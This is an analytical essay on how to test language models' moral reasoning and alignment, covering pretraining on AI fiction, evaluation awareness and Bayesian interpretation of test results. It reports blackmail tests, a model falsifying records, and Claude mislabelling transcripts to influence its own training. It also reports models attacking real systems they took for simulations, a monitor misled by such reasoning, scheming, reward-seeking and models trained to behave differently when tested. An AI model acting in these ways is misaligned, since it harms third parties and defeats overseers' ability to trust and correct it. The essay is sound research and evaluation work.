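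Both halves are necessary, because a model that always said yes would get full marks on a test of irrelevant changes alone. Kilov and colleagues make the same point about their 1,000 cases, where a model that returned the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

A critic could then ask who decides which details are relevant, but people who disagree about a verdict can often agree on that. Utilitarians and their critics both ignore the day of the week and care whether the five can escape. They disagree about whether it matters that a death is a means or a side effect, so a researcher can leave that distinction out or test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with the reasons it gives. If a model labels pushing the stranger wrong because the push uses him as a means, it should also label dropping him through a trapdoor wrong, even though nobody touches him.

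People sometimes change their moral judgments because of details that aren't relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests models on changes known to shift human verdicts, including how a story frames its outcome. Describing the same result as lives saved instead of lives lost can change what people approve of. A model that shifts in the same way resembles people, but it isn't necessarily more competent.

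Researchers can also score the reasons in an answer. For the benchmark MoReBench, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, such as which considerations an answer should mention. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that ordinary answers from three leading models scored between 68% and 72% on 100 of these dilemmas. When they asked the models to write criteria instead, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. They conclude that earlier tests underestimated the models.

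The small models' results in the same experiment make that conclusion less secure. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Even small models may have learned a great deal about ethics, or a long list of general considerations, such as honesty and the interests of everyone affected, may match most criteria for any dilemma. Marking each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores stayed high, the lists would reflect general knowledge rather than attention to the case.

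Consistency also has limits, because someone who always put promises above lives could be consistent and still dangerous. Researchers therefore also need to judge whether the reasons are acceptable. This is easier than choosing a single correct verdict, because they only have to rule out answers that no serious moral view would support.

### People learn from stories too

People also learn ethics from fables, novels and stock cases. Medical students discuss famous patients, and judges reason from earlier decisions. Learning from examples doesn't rule out moral competence, since nearly all morally competent people learned that way.

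This objection is right about where moral knowledge comes from, but the difference between performance and competence depends on what an answer is based on. A nurse who learned about honesty from the story of the boy who cried wolf shows competence when she refuses to falsify a patient's chart, because she is applying the lesson to a situation the story doesn't cover. A model that can do the same shouldn't be judged less competent because it learned from text.

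Perfect stability is not a fair standard either. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. The researchers found comparable effects in models when they placed short emotional stories before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, more than 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, showed no significant change on several of the tests.

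People and models differ in how many of the published answers they have read. Somebody who has never heard of the trolley problem has to work it out, whereas a model has almost certainly trained on discussions of it. A good answer is therefore weaker evidence of competence when it comes from a model, or from a philosophy professor, than when it comes from a newcomer to the problem, so a fair comparison would give both the model and the professor unfamiliar cases. In Kilov and colleagues' experiment with unpublished cases, the philosophers' answers were rated no better than the public's. The philosophers' training on published cases may not have carried over, or the assessors may not have recognised better reasoning.

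## Fiction and simulated worlds

To find out how a model behaves when it has power over people, researchers usually invent a scenario with a company, colleagues, emails and a crisis. The crisis is seldom original. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* have made the machine that turns on people a stock character, and any corpus drawn from the web contains plot summaries, reviews and imitations of these films. A simulated office can therefore be full of details that are absent from the training data and still follow a plot that is present in it.

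Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the plot is in the corpus, that the model recognises the plot in a new version, and, most boldly, that text containing the plot causes the model to behave as it does.

Hardly anyone disputes that a web corpus contains the plot. It is harder to establish that a model recognises it, because a model can recognise something without mentioning it, as some models may have done with the disguised games of tic-tac-toe. Testing the causal claim requires an experiment that changes only the stories.

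A resemblance between fiction and a model's behaviour is weak evidence that the model learned the behaviour from fiction. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner notes that models often misbehave in ways that people had already described online. The models may have learned from those descriptions, but the writers may simply have predicted correctly, or researchers may look only for the failures they expect. A science fiction writer commenting on the article added that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An author thinking carefully about machines and a machine reasoning about its own situation could therefore arrive at the same plot independently. Turner thinks it likely that such descriptions influence models' behaviour, but calls the problem "pretty hypothetical".

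### Training on different stories

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They left one model's corpus unchanged. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL. The list flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, which they replaced with repeated documents from the rest.

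The other two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus documents written by software, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations behave badly, and in the other they behave well. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad action is always tempting because it would help with many goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none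 for the 1,503 textbook scenarios.

The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the pretraining data gives the best evidence about the effect of the ordinary web, since nobody wrote that text with the test in mind. The removal lowered the share of bad choices on both kinds of question, so something in ordinary writing about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. But the removed text included news and technical writing as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show that novels and films were responsible. Tice and colleagues also suggest that the filtered model had learned little about why an AI might deceive people,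 which may explain why it made fewer bad choices.

Adding stories about bad AIs had a surprisingly small effect. The researchers presented the two answers in both orders, so a model that chose at random would pick the bad one half the time, and both 45% and 51% are close to that. The stories made no difference on the textbook questions. The documents about good AIs had a large effect on both kinds of question, although the article questions closely resembled the material in the documents.

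Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including some safety training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories about good AIs. The model trained on stories about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus, so the direction of a story's effect before post-training doesn't reliably predict its direction afterwards. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to identify and remove in later training.

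The researchers had the budget for only one training run per corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were also too weak to work as agents, so the experiment tested which written descriptions of actions they chose, not whether they would take an action such as sending a blackmail email.

### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a stronger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Its researchers made three versions of the pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

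This design makes distance from the stories measurable in a way that it isn't for ordinary web text. The researchers knew exactly which documents they had added, so they could arrange the tests by how much each had in common with those documents. They could then compare the two sets of documents at each distance:

gap = score after good documents − score after bad documents

If the gap is large on nearby tests and close to zero on distant ones, the influence of the stories has a limited range.

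| Test | What it shares with the documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article questions | Scenario, kind of choice | Clear, in the expected direction |
| Textbook questions | Kind of choice | Smaller, same direction |
| Seven chat tests | Some themes | Little difference on five |
| Agent tasks | Some themes, but the model has to act | No significant difference on average |

The version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad documents both scored at least as well as the untreated version on all seven chat tests. Without the bad documents for comparison, the good documents would have looked like a success. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI misconduct may have made the subject more prominent for the model. It also mentions the less encouraging possibility that the documents made the model better at noticing tests.

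The two chat tests with a substantial gap had opposite results. The model trained on bad documents behaved better on questions about difficult trade-offs in human well-being, while the model trained on good documents behaved better on a version of the blackmail test. That test is in chat format, but its plot, blackmail by an AI facing replacement, is close to that of the documents, so similarity of plot may matter more than similarity of format. A single test can't establish that, and the distances in the table are rough. Length, subject and format all change from one row to the next, so we can't tell which change weakened the effect.

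OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The experiment therefore shows how much of the stories' influence survives training in skills, but not what would happen in a released assistant. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of document might work better. Kutasov and colleagues did reduce blackmail with their mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution.

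### One story among millions

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. Some readers objected that stories like this could bring about the behaviour they warn of. The project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current.

The group argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude 4 behaved mostly like the assistant its developers had trained and little like the Terminator. It even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about it. The group also expects developers to devote a growing share of computing power to reinforcement learning on hard problems, which would further reduce the influence of fictional characters.

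Its main empirical example is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents that show Claude constantly exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, known as reward hacking. Claude then reward hacked more often than a version trained on documents in which it never does. The group gives two reasons to discount this result. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, where they stand out far more than a story in a huge corpus would. Even simple post-training on behaviour also removed nearly all of the effect. On this view, fiction changes a model's behaviour only if the story is unusually salient and later training is slight.

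One reader agreed that a single essay hardly matters but thought the group was too dismissive. In the reader's view, a model falls back on characters from pretraining once a situation is far enough from its post-training, as when chatbots that encourage users' delusions resemble literary flatterers such as Iago. This example is weak because training a model to please users would produce flattery even without such characters in the pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues' account of the blackmail test better supports the reader's view.

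Tice and colleagues' results support part of each position. Removing the web's ordinary text about AI changed the models' choices even though nobody had made that text especially salient, which counts against the idea that only prominent text matters. But the team removed almost a tenth of the corpus, whereas a 5,000-token story is one part in 100 million of a 500-billion-token corpus. The documents they added to the main corpus contained a million times as much text as such a story. They also found that adding documents late was more efficient. After post-training, a model that read the good documents only at the very end of its earlier training made 15.2% bad choices, compared with 13.2% for one that read about ten times as many throughout. So timing and quantity both affect how much a story counts, and one more scenario about rogue AI would add very little text and have no advantage in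 timing.

Text about a particular model may be an exception. Transformer reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, that during training the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier experiment at the company, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The transcripts were a tiny part of the corpus, but the deceptive AI in them was Claude. An expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project similarly worried that a later model might identify with a named one.

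*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that the type of AI matters too. Real chatbots in the corpus are overwhelmingly well behaved, while discussions of superintelligence focus on disaster. A model that believed it was a superintelligence might therefore expect itself to behave worse than one that believed it was a chatbot. No experiment backs this argument, but a researcher could test it with two simulated settings that present the same temptation, one describing the AI as an office assistant and the other as the most powerful mind on Earth.

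### A cheaper test

*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, by the forum writer Keavney, proposes an experiment that doesn't require training a model from scratch, which few people can afford to do. A researcher gives the model under test a scenario, worded either dramatically or plainly, in which a language model learns it will be replaced by one with different values. The model under test must either write a science fiction story about the scenario or predict realistically what will happen. For each of the four combinations, the researcher counts how often the AI in the answer misbehaves, perhaps by sabotaging its replacement or copying itself elsewhere.

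More misconduct in the stories than in the predictions would show only that the model can reproduce the plot in a present-day setting. Comparing predictions prompted with dramatic wording to those prompted with plain wording is more interesting. If the dramatic wording produces more misconduct, a storytelling cue has affected what the model predicts would really happen.

Keavney later ran a preliminary experiment of this kind on ChatGPT and Claude, but conceded to a reader that it measured predictions about a hypothetical AI, and that measuring real misconduct would be much better. A model trained on news about Anthropic's blackmail experiment could predict blackmail because that is what the evidence suggests, and still refuse to blackmail anyone itself.

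The effect of the wording is also hard to isolate, because a dramatic description may contain hints that would make any sensible forecaster expect trouble. Keavney points out that the plain version is not necessarily more realistic, since people in real offices have names, personal problems and colourful ways of speaking.

A third instruction would help. It would put the model itself in the role, with working email, and wouldn't ask for a story or a forecast. If dramatic wording led to more blackmail while the facts stayed the same, the researcher would have evidence about how the model acts. That result wouldn't show which text in the corpus was responsible.

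### Simulations of office work

Another approach is to write scenarios that don't involve a threatened AI. Lynch and colleagues set several of their summer 2026 simulations in fairly ordinary workplaces, although the stakes were high and the researchers were looking for failures. In one, a model works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his start-up. The company's files show a $35,000 payment to his own account, and he asks the model to tidy the records before investors see them.

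DeepSeek V4 altered or created records that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Nobody threatens the model in this scenario, and it gains nothing from the fraud. Stories about rebellious machines are a poor explanation for the failure, because the model fails by following instructions. The corpus also contains many stories about dishonest bookkeepers, so the scenario's plot, though different, is not new.

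Some of the clearest results came from an even more mundane task, in which a model read a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing an instruction and had to label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, transcripts with that label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that training would discourage the behavior in transcripts labeled "compliant", its error rate fell to 3.3%.

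Only the stated use of the label had changed, so the label's consequence must have affected the answer. The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems. Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and models from other developers made far fewer errors. The behavior therefore seems more likely to come from values Claude acquired in post-training than from a film about a murderous computer. The experiment shows that a model can act against instructions in a setting with almost no drama.

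Some of the other simulations resemble thrillers. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its company has apparently exaggerated a safety result. A manager resigns, a folder disappears, and the model coaches a frightened employee to raise the matter with outsiders.

A model may doubt that a scenario is real even when its setting is plain. In the scenario about sabotaging an experiment at an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion affected its behaviour. Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues cite work in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

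### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompt described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access. Anthropic initially thought that the models had believed the prompt, arguably with good reason, and that the failure was mainly operational.

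In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that view. It now judged that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic tested whether the models could recognise that evidence. It took the responses that two of the models had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of those models, without the rest of the run. The table compares the share of responses that the copies judged real with the share that the original model treated as real at the time. For the research model, the table covers only the period when the model was investigating whether the internet was real.

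| Model | Seen alone | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

So both models could often identify a real system, but what they had been told and what they had done earlier in the exercise led them to a different reading.

Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may tend to think it is in one. Suppose simulated settings had outnumbered real ones by 1,000 to 1. A sign 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would still leave odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. A second, independent sign of the same strength would make the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Training could therefore explain a wrong first guess, but it can't justify Mythos 5 keeping that guess for most of a run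 of nearly 1,900 actions.

Mythos 5 held to its guess that it was in a simulation by treating signs of reality as evidence that the simulation was elaborate. A perfect replica of the internet would look identical to the real one, so no evidence could count against the guess. But nobody is likely to have built such a replica for a hacking exercise.

Mythos 5's talk of a simulation may also have been partly an excuse. When Anthropic replayed one point in the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. The research model is a better example of an honest mistake, because it ran tests to find out where it was. When Anthropic replayed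 that period with only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, the model never attacked them, though it did look for simulated ones.

The other two models made a different error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, but it also treated outsiders' machines as fair targets. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's rate of action against the target, which was 67% instead of 69%, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%.

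These incidents resemble the altered river puzzle, where one changed condition makes the usual answer wrong. Almost everything in the prompts matched an ordinary exercise, but the targets belonged to real people. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A text-based measure of distance would probably have put the setting close to the models' training, and the models also treated it as familiar.

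The same framing misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate model that checks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation, and about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had concluded that at least part of the setting was fake. This time that conclusion was correct, so the improvement is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 would recognise a real system when it reached one.

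## How novelty changes what behaviour shows

Good behaviour in a new setting should reassure us only to the extent that a trustworthy model is more likely to behave that way than an untrustworthy one. If both are very likely to behave well, the behaviour is almost no evidence of trustworthiness. Novelty matters only because it can change one of these probabilities more than the other.

### Two hypotheses about a well-behaved model

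Bayes' rule makes this exact. In odds form, it is

odds after an observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 3 triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Let R be the hypothesis that a model has robustly good dispositions and so behaves well even in settings its developers never considered. Let L be the hypothesis that it behaves well only in settings its safety training covered and otherwise follows its pretraining prior. Kutasov and colleagues believe Claude 4 models followed that prior in the blackmail test. The table starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. The chances of good behaviour are invented for illustration.

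| Setting | Good behaviour if R | Good behaviour if L | R after good behaviour | R after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by safety training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Not covered, many bad examples in the corpus | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% | 7% |
| Not covered, many good examples in the corpus | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Structurally new | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% | 29% |

Where the corpus is full of bad examples, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2, which raises the probability of R from 50% to 76%. Bad behaviour has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.7, or 1/14, so a single failure lowers the probability from 50% to 7%.

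Safety training covers requests for help with a burglary. It didn't cover the blackmail test before anybody trained models on it, and pretraining text contains many examples of bad behaviour in that kind of setting. An agent that finds a stranger's lost wallet may be in a setting that safety training doesn't cover but that has many good examples in pretraining text, since people in stories often return wallets.

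In a structurally new setting, a model that follows its pretraining prior has no clear example to copy, so the table gives it an even chance of behaving well. A well-meaning model's chance is only 0.8, because it can misjudge a situation that nobody has analysed. People may also disagree about what counts as good behaviour there. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay by Carlsmith, argues that acting well in new settings depends on philosophy, because we use philosophy to decide what our old concepts mean in new cases.

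### The newest setting may not be the most informative

The setting with many bad examples separates the hypotheses better than the structurally new setting, although the latter is the least familiar of the four. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a test changes the probability of R by an average of half the difference between the chances of good behaviour under each hypothesis. The average change is 32.5 percentage points with many bad examples, 15 in the structurally new setting, 2.5 with many good examples and zero in the covered setting.

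A researcher should therefore test models in the setting where the hypotheses' predictions differ most. That setting could be a cliché, such as a machine that finds out somebody is about to switch it off. The familiar plot helps because a model that follows its pretraining prior has a bad example to copy.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often treat strange misbehaviour in new settings as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith is right that both are evidence, though they may not be equally informative. The probability of a hypothesis before a test must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower the probability, a success must raise it.

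A failure can still change R much more than a success does. Where the corpus is full of good examples, a failure lowers R by 17 points and a success raises it by about one, so somebody could reasonably be alarmed by one failure and hardly notice one success. But twenty independent successes in such settings would multiply the odds by 2.9, nearly as much as one success where the examples are bad. Millions of ordinary conversations without a scandal could therefore be real evidence, provided the conversations are independent and safety training didn't cover them.

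### What the conclusion depends on

Changing the invented numbers can reverse the ranking of the settings. The chance of good behaviour under L matters most. If a model without guidance tended to grab whatever power was available, its chance of behaving well in the structurally new setting might be 0.1. The ratio would then be 8, and a success would raise R to 89%, making this the most informative of the four settings. If the model behaved fairly well by default, that chance might be 0.75, and a success would raise R only to 52%.

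Researchers can estimate this number by testing a model before post-training. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on an ordinary corpus made the good choice on 55% of the article questions, while a model also trained on stories about well-behaved AIs did so on 91%. If R again gives a good choice a probability of 0.95, observing one raises the probability of R to 63% for the first model but only to 51% for the second. Better stories in the corpus may therefore improve a model's behaviour but make the test less useful for checking whether its good dispositions are robust. These figures are only a rough guide to today's agents.

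The chance of good behaviour under R matters most when a model fails. With many bad examples in the corpus, reducing that chance from 0.95 to 0.8 lowers the probability of R after a success only from 76% to 73%, but raises it after a failure from 7% to 22%. Two people can therefore agree about what a success means but disagree about a failure if one of them expects even a good model to fail occasionally.

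Prior odds also matter. After a success in the same setting, someone who starts at 9 to 1 against R reaches a probability of only 26%, while someone who starts at 9 to 1 in favour reaches 97%, even though the test multiplies both people's odds by the same factor.

### Other reasons to behave well

R and L aren't the only possibilities. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever parts of a model produced well-rewarded behaviour. Several different motives could have produced that behaviour. The model could be what they call a reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself, or a schemer, which earns reward so that developers will deploy it and it can gain power. It could also have a mix of narrow motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the grader when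 it writes prose.

If the reward is flawed, all of these can score higher than a model that has the goals its developers intended. L is something like a patchwork, and the pretraining prior fills its gaps.

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss honest tests, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that cares more about staying in use declines.

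Honest tests are good at exposing reward-seekers, but a schemer also has a reason to decline. For example, suppose R, reward-seeking and scheming each start with a probability of one third, and the chances of declining are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. If the model declines, R rises to 49% and reward-seeking falls to 5%, but scheming rises to 46%, so the developers have more reason to worry about scheming than before. Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests may select for a competent schemer. They add that a schemer might give itself away by mistaking a test for a real opportunity.

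*Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of related motives plausible.

With so many candidate motives, prior probabilities matter. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, where a motive that fits the training reward perfectly can still be improbable if it was unlikely to begin with. They mention a counting argument for scheming, which is that a vast number of long-term goals would each give a model reason to scheme, while there are far fewer ways to be a reward-seeker. But a reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about long-term plans, and training may favour shorter reasoning.

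One reader objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on an account of what neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because counting treats every goal as equally likely, so the answer depends on how finely we divide up the goals. Similarly, which wooden cube was the oddest depended on whether we measured edge or volume.

Another reader thought priors deserve more attention than fit, because the first dangerous AIs will probably be far from perfectly adapted to their training. Mallen and Shlegeris partly agree. They think pretraining still has a substantial influence on current models, many of which never try the tricks that would have earned more reward, but they expect this influence to shrink as reinforcement learning grows. A model outside the reach of its safety training might then fall back on habits from reinforcement learning, and researchers would have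 to re-estimate its behaviour there.

The most serious omission from the model of selection by behaviour is reflection. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the essay, expected powerful AIs to form their motives largely by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepts the point and says that reflection might be the main cause of AIs' motives. It also expects motives to change while AIs are in use, particularly if the AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate with one another. Dispositions measured before release might therefore not last.

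### The argument from novelty

The case for testing models in new settings often runs like this:

1. The setting is unlike the model's training data.
2. The model therefore can't be copying what it does from that data.
3. Its choice therefore reveals its own dispositions.
4. The same dispositions will guide it when it has real power to do harm.

The first step is hard to establish for a commercial model because outsiders seldom know its training data as well as Feng and colleagues knew their guard models' training set. Even when the setting is new, each later step can be disputed.

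### Copied behaviour is still behaviour

A disposition is a tendency to act, wherever it came from, so the argument is wrong to assume that copying hides a model's real dispositions. If a model learned from thrillers to blackmail people who threaten it, and it does so whenever a situation resembles a thriller, it has a disposition to blackmail, which is as dangerous to the people it targets as one learned any other way.

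The origin does matter for predicting where else the behaviour will occur. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, separates three claims that people often run together:

- (A) The best current safety training, properly applied, prevents flagrant misconduct.
- (B) It doesn't, for whatever reason, which could be as simple as role-play.
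- (C) It doesn't, and the reason is one that theorists predicted, such as that gaining power helps with almost any goal.

The blackmail results are strong evidence against A. The essay argues that they don't help decide between B and C, because copying a story and reasoning towards a goal could both lead to the same email.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the experiment on the first point. He wrote that its purpose was to prove that such cases exist, and that a model that blackmails anyone has failed its training even if the scene is unrealistic. The critic nostalgebraist replied that the scene was so "wildly, intricately bizarre" that it was unclear what real situation it represented, or whether the apparent misconduct would be wrong there. Hubinger's defence works when the claim being tested is as strong as A, because a single clear exception would refute it.

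A single failure is much weaker evidence against R if researchers searched for it. Suppose they try 100 settings, and even a robustly good model has a 5% chance of failing in each. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A failure is also almost certain under L, so finding one hardly favours either hypothesis. The number of failures is far more informative, because we would expect about 5 under R and about 70 under L if the settings have many bad examples.

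To decide between B and C, researchers can change features of a setting one at a time. If a model is copying a plot, removing the drama should reduce its misconduct. If it is pursuing a goal, its misconduct should depend more on whether misconduct would help. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of a setting affected unsanctioned behaviour, six of them strategic. They used Bayesian generalised linear models. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual form of such a model is

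log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Here, p is the chance of misbehaviour, each x records whether a feature is present, and each b is the effect of that feature. An effect of 0.69 would double the odds of misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circular analysis, where the same data is used to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

The methodology essay accompanying their study acknowledges that the samples were small, because building the test environments took so much work, and that the team realised only midway what some of the right questions were. It proposes judging future work by how well it predicts a model's behaviour in settings held back from the analysis. A theory that passed this test would deserve some trust in new settings, even if nobody knew where the behaviour came from.

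*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may not always be a definite answer to whether a model is copying or pursuing a goal. R and L largely avoid this problem because they describe what a model does in different settings. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly use "motivation" to predict a model's outputs, without claiming that anything inside the model resembles a desire.

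### Confused models

A choice reveals little about a model's aims if the model misunderstood the situation. The methodology essay therefore counts an action as misaligned only if the model understood the situation, since an honest mistake can do just as much damage. Novelty makes such mistakes more likely. For example, some of the models that played badly in Rada and Lisý's river story may simply have misread the rules.

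When a model may be confused by a new setting, every likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. Suppose that a model misunderstands half of the new settings it meets and then behaves well or badly at random. In a setting with many bad examples, the chance of good behaviour becomes 0.725 under R and 0.4 under L. A success then raises the probability of R to 64%, and a failure lowers it to 31%. Without the confusion, these figures would be 76% and 7%.

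So making a test stranger can make it less informative, even if it also takes the model further from its training data. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the model factual questions about who can do what and what would happen next. If the model answers correctly and still picks the harmful action, that is much stronger evidence against R than if it had not understood the harm.

### Models that recognise a test

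A model that recognises a test may behave well because it has learned that tests call for caution, or because it is hiding something. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the first case incidental awareness and the second strategic dependence, and points out that nobody can tell them apart by watching the model during the test.

Santos-Grueiro states the problem formally. A test can verify an account of a model's dispositions only if every rival account assigns a different probability to something the tester could observe. If the model can detect any signal that it is in a test and act on it, some rival accounts match perfectly during the test and differ outside it. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

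Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 3.2 3B to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt lacked the signal. This shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are among models that nobody trained to behave this way.

If the model recognises the test only some of the time, its behaviour loses only part of its value as evidence. The table covers the earlier setting with many bad examples, on the assumption that L gives a 0.95 chance of good behaviour whenever the model recognises the test.

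| Chance that the model recognises the test | R after good behaviour | R after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 7% |
| 50% | 60% | 12% |
| 90% | 52% | 30% |

Failures remain informative for longer than successes do. Santos-Grueiro likewise concludes that tests are still useful for finding violations, although passing them can't certify a model. The calculation also assumes that a robustly good model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. That assumption may be too generous, since Claude models broke into real systems partly because they thought the systems were simulated.

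One response is to build more convincing tests. Carlsmith discusses "fake rogue options", in which researchers try to make an AI believe it has a real chance to escape control. If these always worked, they would largely solve the problem that some dangerous situations can't be tested safely. But a capable AI might recognize them as fake, and some fakes are much harder to make than to detect. Carlsmith's example is a future in which somebody has factored RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. To fake this, researchers would have to find the factors themselves, but an AI could check them by multiplying.

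Researchers can at least ask a model about harmless examples to measure how well it distinguishes real settings from staged ones. They may also be able to change the model's beliefs by intervening on its internals, or add noise to those internals and see whether hidden tendencies emerge. Carlsmith thinks these methods are worth pursuing but that nobody should count on them.

Carlsmith also distinguishes training on a detector of scheming from validating with it. Suppose a process produces equal numbers of R and L models, which pass a test with the original chances of 0.95 and 0.3. If developers discard every model that fails and start again, the first model to pass has a 76% chance of being R, however many they discarded. If they instead train each failing model until it passes, every model eventually passes, so the chance stays at 50% unless the training also improved the model's dispositions.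 In practice, developers change their methods after each failure, so repeated validation can also gradually select for models that hide their faults, though Carlsmith expects this to happen more slowly than with direct training.

### Tests that share a hidden familiarity

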